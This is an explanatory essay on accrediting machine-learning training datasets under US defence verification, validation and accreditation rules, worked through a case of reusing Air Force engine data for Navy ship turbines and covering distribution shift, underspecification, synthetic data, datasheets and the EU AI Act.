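# Accrediting a Machine-Learning Dataset for Uses Beyond Its Original Mission

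## What it means to accredit a training dataset

Suppose the US Air Force holds several years of sensor readings from aircraft engines, and one of its authorities has approved them for training a model that predicts when an engine will need repair. The Navy, which runs gas turbines in its ships, asks to train its own model on the same readings. Someone then has to decide whether the approval covers the Navy's use.

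Accrediting a training dataset means officially deciding that the data are acceptable for a stated purpose, normally training a machine-learning model for a particular job. The term comes from US defence practice, where accreditation follows two technical checks called verification and validation. Accreditation always applies to a dataset for a specific use, so a change of use can remove the grounds for approval even if the data stay the same.

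### How a model depends on its examples

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, developers choose a flexible formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure sets those numbers from examples to produce a model. For engine repair, an example might pair an hour of readings (temperature, vibration, fuel flow) with a label recording whether the engine failed within the next fifty flying hours. The procedure computes a prediction from the readings, compares it with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with more examples, usually for many thousands of rounds.

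According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward interpretation. A reviewer who has to approve a trained fault predictor therefore cannot tell from its parameters whether it depends on the air being dry. The reviewer has to study the training examples or test the model.

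Developers divide their examples into portions. Training data set the parameters. Validation data let developers compare versions of the model and notice when more training has stopped helping. Test data stay out of the process until the end, and give an estimate of how the finished model will do on examples it has not met. In one common scheme, k-fold cross-validation, developers cut everything except the test data into k parts, train on all but one, check against the part left out, and rotate until each part has had its turn. (Validation in this sense is a different thing from the official step of the same name. The clash is unlucky, and there is no getting rid of it.)

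All these portions usually come out of one pile. The training distribution is the population of situations, with their frequencies, from which the developers drew that pile. Call it $P$. If $f$ is the model and $L(f(x), y)$ is the cost of predicting $f(x)$ when the truth is $y$, then the test score estimates the expected cost

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[L(f(x), y)].$$

The Navy needs $R_Q(f)$, where $Q$ is the population of situations in which ships' turbines operate. The formula connects the two quantities only if $P$ and $Q$ are related in some known way. Inputs like those $P$ produces are in-distribution, while inputs that $P$ would rarely or never produce are out-of-distribution. Any difference between $P$ and $Q$ is a distribution shift.

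A shift in the mix of operating conditions can raise a model's error rate even when the dataset covers all of them. Suppose 90 per cent of the readings come from temperate bases and 10 per cent from desert ones, and the model errs on 2 per cent of the temperate cases and 12 per cent of the desert cases. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 per cent. For a squadron that does 80 per cent of its flying from desert bases, the same model's error rate would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 12 = 10 per cent. The ship is a harder case because, if no engine in the dataset was exposed to salt spray, there is no salt-spray error rate to include in the calculation.

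### The vocabulary of approving simulations

The official terms predate the current interest in machine learning. Armed forces use simulations partly as substitutes for live trials, so someone has to judge whether a given simulation is good enough for the decision that depends on it. The Department of Defense had an instruction on this by May 2003, and replaced it in 2009 and again in September 2024. The department's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) replaced its operational testers' own memoranda on simulation, from 2002 and 2016.

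*DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), the Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.61, sets out the general rules now in force. Its glossary defines verification as determining that a model or simulation and its associated data accurately represent the developer's description and specifications. Validation means determining how accurately they represent the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Accreditation is the official certification that a model or simulation is "acceptable for use for a specific purpose".

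A missile simulation can pass verification because its code correctly solves the developers' equations, yet do badly at validation because those equations ignore crosswind. That omission may not matter when engineers compare two fuel tanks, but it may make the simulation unusable for estimating hit rates. Verification and validation provide the evidence, and accreditation is a named person or organisation's decision, based on that evidence, to accept the simulation for a particular use.

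Accreditation therefore depends on the "specific intended use", which the Department of Defense defines as a detailed statement of purpose. The statement includes the class of problems the user wants to address (such as a decision to field a system or a trade-off study), how the user will apply the model and data, and the kind of output. This list fits a simulation better than a dataset. It omits climate, type of sensor, the people who will act on a prediction, and the consequences of a missed fault. Those details make up the mission context, and they matter to the Navy's request because an Air Force workshop can pull an engine for inspection overnight, while a captain in mid-ocean may have to choose between shutting a turbine down and running it to destruction. The list is open-ended, so an authority can add the mission context to it.

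The department also requires the record to include at least the version of the data, the intended use, the accreditation criteria, the sources and their dates, the limitations and assumptions that reviewers found, and the decision with the name of whoever made it. The amount of work may vary with the importance and risk of the use.

The instruction never mentions machine learning, so whether all this applies to a training dataset is a matter of interpretation. The glossary entry for accreditation covers models and simulations but omits data. That looks like loose drafting, because the policy paragraph and the entries for accreditation authority and accreditation criteria all include "associated data". The word "model" is harder to apply. In the instruction it means a representation of a system or process, and the Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that the machine-learning sense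 is different and that the distinction is important. In the same guidebook, the department nevertheless interprets the instruction as requiring verification, validation and accreditation of both the trained model and the data used to build and assess it. That interpretation is sensible, since bad data produce bad models, but the guidebook is advisory.

### What the three steps mean for training data

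The guidebook turns each step into questions about a dataset. The table puts them beside the engine readings.

| Step | Question about the training data | In the engine case |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Are the data correct, correctly labelled, well formatted, properly scaled, relevant, sufficient in number and variety, and free of tampering and unwanted bias? | Does every "failure" label match a repair record? Do all bases log temperature in the same unit? |
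| Validation | Do the data cover the intended mission, in realistic proportions, with labels for everything that matters to it? | Do desert bases and old engines appear about as often as they do in service? Do the labels separate a failed bearing from a failed sensor? |
| Accreditation | For which tests and missions could someone train an appropriate model on these data? | This engine type only, or helicopters too, or ships? |

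Validation also covers privacy, secrecy, and whether any synthetic data (generated rather than recorded) are equivalent to real data. For accreditation, the Department of Defense adds the operating environment, the range of mission goals, how people and the machine will work together, and any associated simulations. It expects testers to take part in all this from before development until after fielding, and it anticipated that someone might then want the data accredited for a new mission area, as the Navy does.

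Each military service or agency decides who may accredit a dataset. The guidebook's one firm prediction on this point is that testers will insist on being the accrediting authority for any data reserved for independent testing.

The sources differ somewhat on where in the work accreditation happens. In the guidebook, verification is part of cleaning and normalising the data, while validation and accreditation both depend on how developers sample a working set from all the available data. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), a presentation of the guidebook by two staff members of the Institute for Defense Analyses, puts sampling and partitioning under validation and matches accreditation with a test portion for a particular application. This second arrangement is more practical because it ties the accreditation decision to something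 a tester can measure.

Accrediting a dataset under the guidebook means judging that someone *could* train an appropriate model on it, but a careless team can still train a poor model on excellent data. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical case of a chemical-agent detector whose developers are rewarded for catching attacks. They train it with a heavy penalty for missed attacks, so false alarms increase and the system may become unusable on real missions. The fault lies in the training objective, and the same air samples might have supported a good detector. A failed model is therefore weak evidence against a dataset, and although a successful model is better evidence in its favour, that evidence covers only the conditions in which the model was tested.

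### Four questions about use outside the accreditation

To its main question about accreditation the Department of Defense attaches four more, all about what lies beyond the approved use.

1. Can anyone extrapolate the consequences of using the data for other purposes? The Navy would want an estimate of how many failing turbines a model would miss before it fitted that model to a ship.
2. Does performance degrade gracefully at the boundaries, or can it suddenly break? Error might creep from 3 to 5 per cent as the intake air grows more humid. It might also stay at 3 per cent up to some level of humidity and then leap to 40.
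3. Can testers map where performance changes abruptly and where it changes smoothly? Knowing that a sudden break exists somewhere is of little use to a ship's engineer, who needs the humidity at which it occurs.
4. What additional testing and evaluation would it take to validate the dataset for a new test or mission? An answer would turn the Navy's request into a plan with a cost.

The guidebook lists these as questions of interest but gives no method for answering them. Only a model trained on a dataset can degrade or break, because the dataset itself has no performance. Two models with the same training data may behave differently at the same boundary, so any answer has to name the model, or at least the family of models and how they are trained.

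According to another part of the guidebook, prediction errors in machine learning often don't follow the bell curve that classical statistics assumes. Extreme errors are not unusual, "especially for inputs far from the center" of the data, and small changes in an input can produce large changes in the output. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the web page of the responsible Department of Defense testing office, explains the underlying difficulty. Testers can interpolate between their test points, and extrapolate beyond them, when they can describe the shape of a system's performance. Physics supplies most of that shape for an aircraft wing, but machine learning has no comparable theory. The office concludes only that this makes the shape difficult to describe, which leaves room for partial methods.

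### One use or many

The instruction and the guidebook differ slightly on what an accreditation is. Under the instruction, someone proposes one dataset for one specific intended use, and the authority approves or declines. In the guidebook, the question is which missions a given dataset can be accredited for, and the answer is a list. Evidence from a single mission can be enough for the instruction's yes-or-no decision, but no amount of testing in one mission will settle the guidebook's question, because it also covers missions that nobody has yet described.

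The guidebook contains both ideas. The same subsection repeats that accreditation is for a specific intended use, and describes it as a judgement that the data serve "well enough for the particular application". It is probably most workable to keep the narrow sense for the decision and to treat the wide question as a forecast of which further accreditations are likely to succeed. The Air Force's approval would then not cover the ships, however good the engine data are. The Navy would need its own accreditation, and the Air Force's evidence may or may not help with it.

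An authority may write a broad intended use, such as fault prediction for any gas turbine on any platform, but reviewers would then need evidence for every part of that claim, including ships, at the validation step. The Department of Defense encourages reuse more modestly. It recommends standard templates so that others can find and use the evidence, and an assessment of a simulation's history of use and past accreditations.

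### Guidance and demand in 2026

Jordan and Sparrow explain that the Department of Defense's instructions set out what it requires and its guidebooks explain how to do it. But the department reported in the guidebook that, when it was written, nobody had issued official guidance on how training data could meet the instruction's requirements for data. Haga, Dennis and colleagues (2024) observed in *Data Verification Validation and Accreditation for AI Enabled Capabilities* that organisations often carry out these steps "in an ad-hoc manner". They also held that existing frameworks for checking data apply to AI, so what is missing is official procedure more than ideas.

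Official publications since then have done little to fill this gap. The policy chapter of a companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), restates the instruction's rule but adds no procedure for training data. In mid-May 2026, the testing office's page still described formally approved policy as "not yet available" and referred readers to the guidebook in the meantime.

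A second edition of the guidebook is planned. The first edition raised the possibility of a fuller treatment of accrediting data and models, but the additions that Jordan and Sparrow announced in June 2025 were generative AI, risk management, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and formal methods (mathematical proof about software). The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed no second edition in late June 2026. This is only moderate evidence that the edition had not been published, because the log also omits the September 2025 companion volume.

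*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires a cross-functional team to complete a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models by 1 June 2027, including test procedures and documentation requirements. The framework's documentation rules could affect datasets, but the section is about models, and Congress did not ask for a way to accredit datasets.

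Meanwhile the department has begun opening its data to internal reuse. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that gave every component 30 days to deliver its current data catalogues to the Chief Digital and AI Office. The office may direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a "valid purpose", and components must justify any refusal of its requests within seven days. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* summarises a companion memorandum that turns part of the department's analytics system into a War Data Platform with standardised access for AI applications.

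More people will now be able to find and obtain data that somebody else collected for another job. Requests like the Navy's will probably become more common, although no published count confirms this. A valid purpose for seeing data is much easier to establish than a validated use. A Navy engineer may be entitled to study the engine readings even though they may be a poor basis for a shipboard model. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *Pathway to AI Readiness* includes a self-assessment question on how complete an organisation's data are for their intended use, which is useful but well short of an accreditation.

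The strategy does not mention accrediting data. It lists testing and certification among the areas where the Department of War wants to remove "blockers", and it creates a monthly board with power to waive non-statutory requirements. The accreditation rule comes from a departmental instruction, so the board appears able to waive it, though it might not.

In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), writing as a Navy engineering officer, credits the January orders with solving the problem of finding data but sees problems remaining after that. Differences in labels, formats and access rules can prevent a service from retraining a model for its own environment, and they also hinder its testers when they need data independent of the contractor's. Courtney discusses nearly the same engine case, except that the Navy wants to adapt a finished Air Force model. The Navy's testers would evaluate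 the model from the beginning and would not even have to review the Air Force's evidence, because each service sets its own thresholds for sample sizes and statistical methods. For the data problem, Courtney favours a common standard for data cards, which are short records of where a dataset came from and how its developers prepared it, and for the matching records on models. Such a standard would make datasets easier to compare, but it would not settle whether readings from 10,000 metres are relevant to a turbine at sea level.

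## Can approval for one use support another?

A Navy engineer who wanted to rely on the Air Force's approval of the engine readings could argue like this:

1. The evidence behind the approval shows that the data are sound.
2. Ships' turbines resemble aircraft engines in the respects that matter for predicting faults.
3. The Navy knows what those respects are.
4. Training data largely determine how a trained model behaves.

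Therefore a model that the Navy trains on the readings should predict faults at sea about as well as the Air Force's model does in the air.

This is an argument from analogy, so true premises would make the conclusion likely but not certain. The Navy would still need its own accreditation, but a good argument could make it much cheaper by letting the Navy cite the Air Force's reports instead of repeating the work. The argument needs a separate premise that the resemblance is known, because if the two kinds of engine are alike in ways nobody has identified, the Navy's model may work, but no authority has grounds for approving it in advance.

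### Whether soundness carries over

Some of the old evidence carries over. The Air Force's checks on label accuracy, units and tampering still hold for anyone who uses the same version of the data.

Other findings depend on the use. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) starts from a standard definition of quality as the degree to which a thing's characteristics fulfil requirements. By that definition, new requirements can lower a dataset's quality even if the data stays the same. The labels in the engine data record whether an engine failed within the next fifty flying hours. Even if every label is accurate, the labelling is wrong for the Navy, because a ship's turbine has no flying hours and a captain leaving port for six weeks needs a much longer warning.

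Under the Department of Defense's tests, such labels would pass verification but fail validation. But even some of the verification questions depend on the mission. There must be enough data to train a model "with the desired functions", and the Navy may want different functions.

The engineer's best reply is the narrower claim that the old evidence shows the data accurately record what the Air Force set out to record. The Navy can sometimes derive what else it needs from the same data. For example, if the files include repair dates and running hours, its staff can compute new labels for a six-week horizon.

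Picard and colleagues, who work for French rail and aerospace companies among others, take a harsher view of borrowed data. They call building a dataset from off-the-shelf data a common but bad practice, and they want to involve an expert on the recording equipment who can anticipate how faults and processing, such as image compression, affect the data. Borrowers often lack such an expert. The objection is strongest for data that arrive without their history, and the Navy could meet much of it by also borrowing an Air Force sensor engineer.

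### How missions differ

Two missions can differ in several ways, which require different remedies. As before, $P$ is the population behind the training data, $Q$ is the population in the new mission, $x$ is a set of readings, and $y$ is its label.

| What differs | Example at sea | Would more Air Force data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: $Q(x) \neq P(x)$ | Denser intake air, salt spray | Yes, for conditions that are rare in the data; never, for conditions that are absent |
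| Class frequencies: $Q(y) \neq P(y)$ | Failures are five times as common | Often unnecessary, because developers can correct the output |
| Relation of input to label: $Q(y \mid x) \neq P(y \mid x)$ | A vibration that signals a worn bearing in an aircraft comes from a healthy propeller shaft | Never |
| Categories: $Q$ includes values of $y$ that $P$ lacks | Salt corrosion of the blades, for which there is no label | Never |
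| Costs of error: $L$ changes | A needless shutdown leaves the ship adrift | Usually unnecessary |

The most familiar difference between uses is a change in inputs. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a system trained on photographs of stop signs in ordinary conditions, which would have difficulty recognising signs in harsh ones. In another example, a robot's success at grasping objects drops drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes. If harsh conditions are merely rare in the old data, collecting more data in the same way will eventually supply enough examples of them.

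When a dataset doesn't cover the conditions of a new use, engineers can sometimes use physics in place of the missing data. Turbine engineers routinely convert temperatures and speeds to what they would have been on a standard day at sea level. Readings from 10,000 metres may then be quite informative about a turbine in a ship's hull where the differences come from thinner and colder air, but no such formula exists for the effects of salt.

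Class frequencies are easier to deal with than they look, provided that failing engines give the same readings in both missions and only their number changes. By Bayes' rule, the odds of failure given the readings change by a single factor:

$$\frac{Q(\text{fail}\mid x)}{Q(\text{sound}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{fail}\mid x)}{P(\text{sound}\mid x)}\times\frac{Q(\text{fail})/Q(\text{sound})}{P(\text{fail})/P(\text{sound})}.$$

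Suppose 1 per cent of the Air Force's recorded hours come shortly before a failure, compared with 5 per cent of the Navy's. The factor is about 5.2. If the model gives a set of readings a 30 per cent chance of failure, the odds are 3 to 7. Multiplying by the factor raises them to about 2.2 to 1, or a 69 per cent chance. The Navy needs its own failure rate for this calculation, but no new sensor data.

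The proviso often doesn't hold in practice. The National Academies describe a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used on a very different group of patients, such as military veterans. They treat this as a change in how common the various cases are, which matters because learning methods keep overall error low by accepting more mistakes on rare cases. But veterans may also be older or have other illnesses, so the same disease may look different in their scans. Correcting for how common each case is would not remove the errors caused by that difference.

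When the relation between input and label changes, more data from the old mission can do harm. Training on another million flying hours would make the model assign a higher probability to a worn bearing when it detects a particular vibration, and at sea that diagnosis would be wrong. Adding a field for how the engine is mounted would make the two missions differ in their inputs instead, but the model could learn nothing about ships from that field because its value would be the same in every Air Force entry.

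New categories cause less visible errors. A classifier trained on five faults has to assign a sixth to one of the five, or to "sound". The National Academies explain that the new fault may not register as unusual, because deep learning systems tend to represent only the features they need to separate the classes they trained on. If salt corrosion differs from ordinary wear along some other feature, the model may represent the two in nearly the same way. The report also notes that in open environments novel objects turn up even inside the approved conditions of use, so its remedy is to keep collecting new examples and retraining indefinitely.

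Changed costs belong in the list although the data and the world may be exactly as before. If $p$ is the chance of failure, and $C_F$ and $C_M$ are the costs of a false alarm and a missed fault, an operator should act when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If a needless inspection costs an Air Force workshop 1 unit and a missed fault costs 20, the workshop should inspect when the predicted probability of a fault is above about 5 per cent. For a ship on which a needless shutdown costs 10 units and a missed fault 40, the threshold is 20 per cent. The Navy can change the threshold in an afternoon, but the new one will work only if the model's probabilities are accurate near 20 per cent, and perhaps nobody has checked whether they are.

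The second premise is therefore false for the Navy's current request because of the salt. The engineer's best option is to narrow the request until the new use resembles the approved one. An application limited to bearing faults, in turbines with filtered intakes and with vibration from the shaft measured separately, might well succeed, though it would be less useful.

### Knowing which resemblances matter

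An engineer can list the causes of turbine failure and compare the two missions on each one, but a model may rely on something that isn't on the list. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as critical evidence for bears. An engine dataset could easily contain a similar cue. If technicians downloaded readings more often from engines they already suspected were failing, the interval between readings would predict failure very well, but it would stop doing so on a ship whose logger runs at a fixed rate.

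According to the Department of Defense, neither developers nor operators typically know in advance which relationships in the data will have the most predictive power. This is a serious problem for the third premise, because the missions have to be compared before the Navy trains its model. The Navy can partly address it by restricting the model to inputs whose physical connection with failure is understood, leaving out the download times and anything else that looks like a by-product of record-keeping. The model would probably lose some accuracy, and the list of inputs would still depend on someone having thought of the download times.

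A simulation approved for one use may need more testing for another, even if the mission stays the same. In the guidebook, the Department of Defense considers simulations already verified, validated and accredited for feeding artificial inputs to conventional software. It says they need additional testing before they feed inputs to a machine-learning system, because machine learning is sensitive to high-dimensional and possibly high-frequency features that people, analogue systems and conventional software ignore.

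Suppose a simulator generates exhaust temperatures once a second for a conventional program that averages them over five minutes and sounds an alarm above a limit. Reviewers approved the simulator after finding that its averages closely matched real ones. Each average reduces 300 readings to one number, so the comparison did not test how readings varied within the five minutes. The simulated temperatures could be smooth even though real sensor readings jitter. This difference would not affect the conventional program, because averaging removes the jitter. A neural network that receives all 300 readings may use the jitter, and the earlier approval provides no evidence about whether the simulator reproduces it.

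More generally, let $T(x)$ be whatever the old software extracts from its input $x$. Validation showed that $T$ has nearly the same distribution on simulated inputs as on real ones. This finding also applies to any other program whose output depends only on $T(x)$, but a trained model's output usually depends on more than that. Whether simulated data resembles real data "in the respects that matter" therefore depends on the program that will use it as well as on the mission. Likewise, if reviewers approved the dataset of engine readings for a simple statistical model of monthly averages, their approval is weak support for training a deep network on the raw traces.

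The department warns that fresh approval of a simulation "can be expensive and time-consuming and may not succeed". The difficulties it lists include small timing errors in simulated sensors and features of the real environment that nobody knew to simulate. Live tests usually cover only a small part of the conditions of interest. Some methods can validate a simulation from limited live data, but the department concedes that they don't work for conditions with no live data, where the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear.

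Simulations also produce training data, and the department's warning about such data is stronger. Synthetic data may come from an accredited simulation, from altering or blending real records, or simply from filling in missing values with averages. The department considers it difficult enough to judge whether such data support the current mission, "much less which other missions and environments they might also adequately support". Reviewers may need to understand how the data were generated, and any simulation that produced them may need further accreditation for that purpose.

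Because engine failures are rare, an Air Force team might be tempted to simulate records of failing engines and mix them with real records of sound ones. If the simulated records have any telltale trait, such as temperatures rounded to two decimal places, a model can score almost perfectly by learning to tell simulated records from real ones. A test set mixed in the same way would not reveal the problem.

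The department recommends checking whether the model performs differently on real and synthetic inputs, and comparing the two sets by principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. If the results differ greatly, something is probably wrong with the synthetic data. Similar results don't show that the synthetic data is sound, because the analysis concentrates on large variations and the features that worry the department in simulations can be faint. A more thorough check would be to train a second model to tell real records from synthetic ones. If it succeeds, the records differ in some way that the fault predictor might use too.

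### Same data, different models

The fourth premise has reasonable support. Picard and colleagues write that training data largely determine how a machine-learning system behaves, and they compare the data's role to that of binary code in a conventional system. Reviewers of a conventional train-control program can sometimes establish from the code alone that a property holds, whatever data the program later receives. A trained model has no code they can use this way, so they turn to its data.

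However, "largely" still allows for many exceptions. The National Academies treat training data as a specification that is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. For inputs that fall between the examples, safety depends on assuming smoothness, which means roughly that an input midway between two known cases should get an answer midway between theirs. They add that smoothness is inherently difficult for some algorithms. For inputs outside the range of the examples, there is less basis for judging safety.

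D'Amour and colleagues gave the problem its current name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on the usual test. Their introductory example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate $\beta - \gamma$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $\gamma$ the recovery rate, so early case counts reveal only the difference. With $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ per day, the curve begins just as it does with 0.5 and 0.3, and more counts from the first two weeks would hardly help to tell the two cases apart. Yet in the standard model, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 9 per cent in the second.

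Neural networks have many more parameters than an epidemic model, and their training starts from random values. D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of image classifiers that differed only in those starting values. The classifiers' scores were nearly identical on the standard test but varied more on pixelated or otherwise degraded images. Scores for models that detected diabetic eye disease also varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data. In the notation used earlier, the models had about the same $R_P(f)$ but different $R_Q(f)$.

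A later method, from Lee, Yao and Finn's *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), uses the surplus of models. It trains several predictors to agree on the labelled data but disagree on unlabelled data from the new setting, then uses a small number of new labels to choose among them. For the Navy, this would mean recording ordinary ship data and paying for a few careful inspections. The method is promising, but it needs data from the new mission, which the argument for reuse was supposed to make unnecessary.

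A defender of the premise can point out that accreditation, as the guidebook describes it, requires only that someone *could* train an appropriate model on the data. If three of twenty models trained on the Air Force's readings work on ships, the data meet that requirement, but the Air Force's test scores can't show which three work. The Navy could train all twenty and measure how far their predictions differ on unlabelled ship readings, which would take few resources. Wide disagreement would show that the Air Force data don't determine what a model will predict for ships, but agreement would be only partly reassuring because all twenty may have learned the same download schedule.

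The premise has also weakened since 2020, as many developers now adapt a large model that another company trained on other data. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* quotes Brett Markham, deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, as saying in May 2026 that the agency has "neither the time nor the expertise" to build frontier models from scratch. When a team adapts a bought-in model, the accredited dataset is only the last and smallest influence on the result, and training on narrow examples has sometimes changed how such models behave on unrelated tasks.

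### Accrediting the model instead

If a dataset leaves so much open, an authority might do better to accredit finished models. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and other imagery for the US armed forces, has taken this approach. NGA (2024) announced a pilot programme called the Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models. The agency was preparing a large purchase of labelled data at about the same time, according to Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition* (2024), but the accreditation it announced was for models. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reports that the agency hoped the pilot would eventually lead to common standards for such models across the Department of Defense.

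SpaceNews reports that by May 2026 the agency was inviting companies to submit computer-vision models to a 90-day accreditation process. Companies that pass could have an advantage in competing for contracts, since their models would count as vetted for operational use.

NGA describes its accreditation as an evaluation of "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". The announcement lists no criteria, so an outsider can't tell how closely an approval is tied to a particular mission. "Operational use" covers many different conditions. A model that finds aircraft reliably on desert runways may miss them on snow, and a second agency that wanted to use it there would still have to argue that the new use resembles the approved one.

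Accrediting a model partly resolves underspecification, because the authority examines one fixed set of parameters and can measure what the model does. The approval then holds only while those parameters stay unchanged. The Department of Defense acknowledges that frequent updates and retraining place a particular burden on accreditation, because someone must judge which revised models and new applications need revalidation. When the department wrote the guidebook, the military services had published no procedures for making that judgement, and none for datasets either. The department also foresees systems in which the government cannot query the machine-learning component separately, so testers could examine only the whole system's behaviour.

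It is better to accredit the model than the dataset when deciding whether to install a fault predictor in a ship. But the Navy wants to train a model that does not exist yet, so the data are all it can examine for now. Accrediting a dataset is most useful at this stage, because it can rule out unsuitable data before anyone spends money on training.

### Writing down what the data are for

Whoever makes these judgements will depend heavily on the data card. The Department of Defense recommends that each card give:

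- the source, ideally with contact information;
- the purpose and date of collection;
- a description of the entries and labels, with examples;
- every transformation or addition, including synthetic data;
- known limitations and risks.

The list has no entry for permitted or forbidden uses. A reader has to infer them from the purpose and the limitations.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Gebru and colleagues, proposes that a dataset's creators document it in a sheet modelled on those that accompany electronic components. In the section on uses, the creators state which tasks people have already used the dataset for, which others it might suit, and which nobody should use it for. They also explain whether anything about its composition or collection could affect future uses. A warning against using the data for engines exposed to salt, for example, would be valuable to the Navy. But the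 creators usually write the sheet before anyone has thought of ships. Plain facts, such as the range of altitudes and the type of intake filter, may help a later reader more than a list of approved uses, because the reader can compare them with a mission that the creators never imagined.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, makes the provider of a finished high-risk system responsible for the suitability of its data. The training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete "in view of the intended purpose". As far as that purpose requires, they must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Data that meet these requirements for one product may therefore not meet them for another. The Act does not approve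 a dataset for a permanent list of uses, and a provider who reuses data for a new purpose must show again that they are suitable.

Article 10 also lets a provider meet the requirements with a combination of datasets. A provider with plenty of aircraft readings and a few hundred hours of ship readings could therefore use both, as long as together they represent the new setting. A datasheet would help the provider assemble the evidence, but the dataset creators' opinion that the data suit turbines in general would not be enough to meet the requirements.

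None of these requirements applies yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk obligations, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the Act's Annex III categories and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products under Annex I. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish technical standards, and providers who follow those standards will be presumed to comply.

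The Act excludes systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European navy could train its fault predictor on borrowed aircraft data without having to comply with Article 10. The exclusion depends on the system's use, regardless of where the data came from, so a European electricity company that trained a safety component for its own gas turbines on the same military readings could fall under the article in full.

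## Where a dataset's coverage ends

A Navy engineer might learn from the Air Force's datasheet that the engines flew at up to 12,000 metres, in air between −60 and 45 °C. Ships' turbines run at sea level in air between −10 and 40 °C, so they fall within both ranges. They could still fall outside the dataset's coverage if its boundary were defined differently.

The Navy wants to know the operating envelope, the set of conditions in which there is evidence that a model trained on the data performs acceptably. *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020) defines it more loosely as everything to which a system can generalise. Nobody can observe the envelope of a model that doesn't exist yet, so engineers draw a boundary around the data and hope it roughly matches the envelope.

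### Ranges and convex hulls

The simplest boundary is the lowest and highest value of each variable. These limits form a rectangle with two variables and a bounding box with more. The box is easy to compute, but it includes combinations that the dataset doesn't cover. For example, a box that extends to 11,000 metres and 40 °C includes both together, although air at that altitude is never that hot. A box has four corners with two variables and over a million with 20, and most of them may contain no data. A ship's turbine could run at a temperature, pressure and shaft speed that are each ordinary for an aircraft engine but never occur together in one.

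The convex hull cuts off the empty corners. In two dimensions it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the data points. Formally, it contains every weighted average of the training examples $x_i$:

$$x=\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

A hull includes any gaps within the data. If the Air Force had recorded its engines only at idle and at cruising power, a turbine at half power would lie between the two clusters and therefore inside the hull, even though the dataset had no readings near it.

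Many researchers define interpolation as prediction inside the hull and extrapolation as prediction outside it, and expect models to do better inside. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that this expectation fails when there are many variables. They begin with a theorem about $N$ points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull of the others if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$, and almost certainly outside if $N$ is below it. For 20 variables, that threshold is about 50 points. Five minutes of exhaust temperatures, recorded once a second, form one point in 300 dimensions, where the threshold is about $5\times10^{42}$. The theorem describes a limit, so these figures are rough, but the second is far more recordings than any air force could collect.

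Balestriero and colleagues also tested images, because real data aren't scattered evenly through a ball. They used a trained network to convert each image to 512 numbers, kept 10, 20 or 30 of them at random, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Test images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
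| CIFAR (very small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

These test images come from the same collections as the training images, and modern networks classify them very well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that working models extrapolate nearly all the time, and that being outside the hull is a poor indicator of performance.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but argues that it was measured in the wrong space. If two training points lie on a curved road, the places between them along the road are off the straight line that joins them. Those places are therefore outside the hull, even though a driver would pass through them to get from one point to the other. Bonnasse-Gahot trained fairly simple networks on MNIST and CIFAR images, took the 128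 numbers in each network's last hidden layer, and compressed them with an autoencoder, a second network that learns to reduce data to a few numbers and reconstruct the data from those numbers. Eight numbers, or sometimes four, preserved the classifier's accuracy. In that compressed space, the vast majority of test images were inside the hull.

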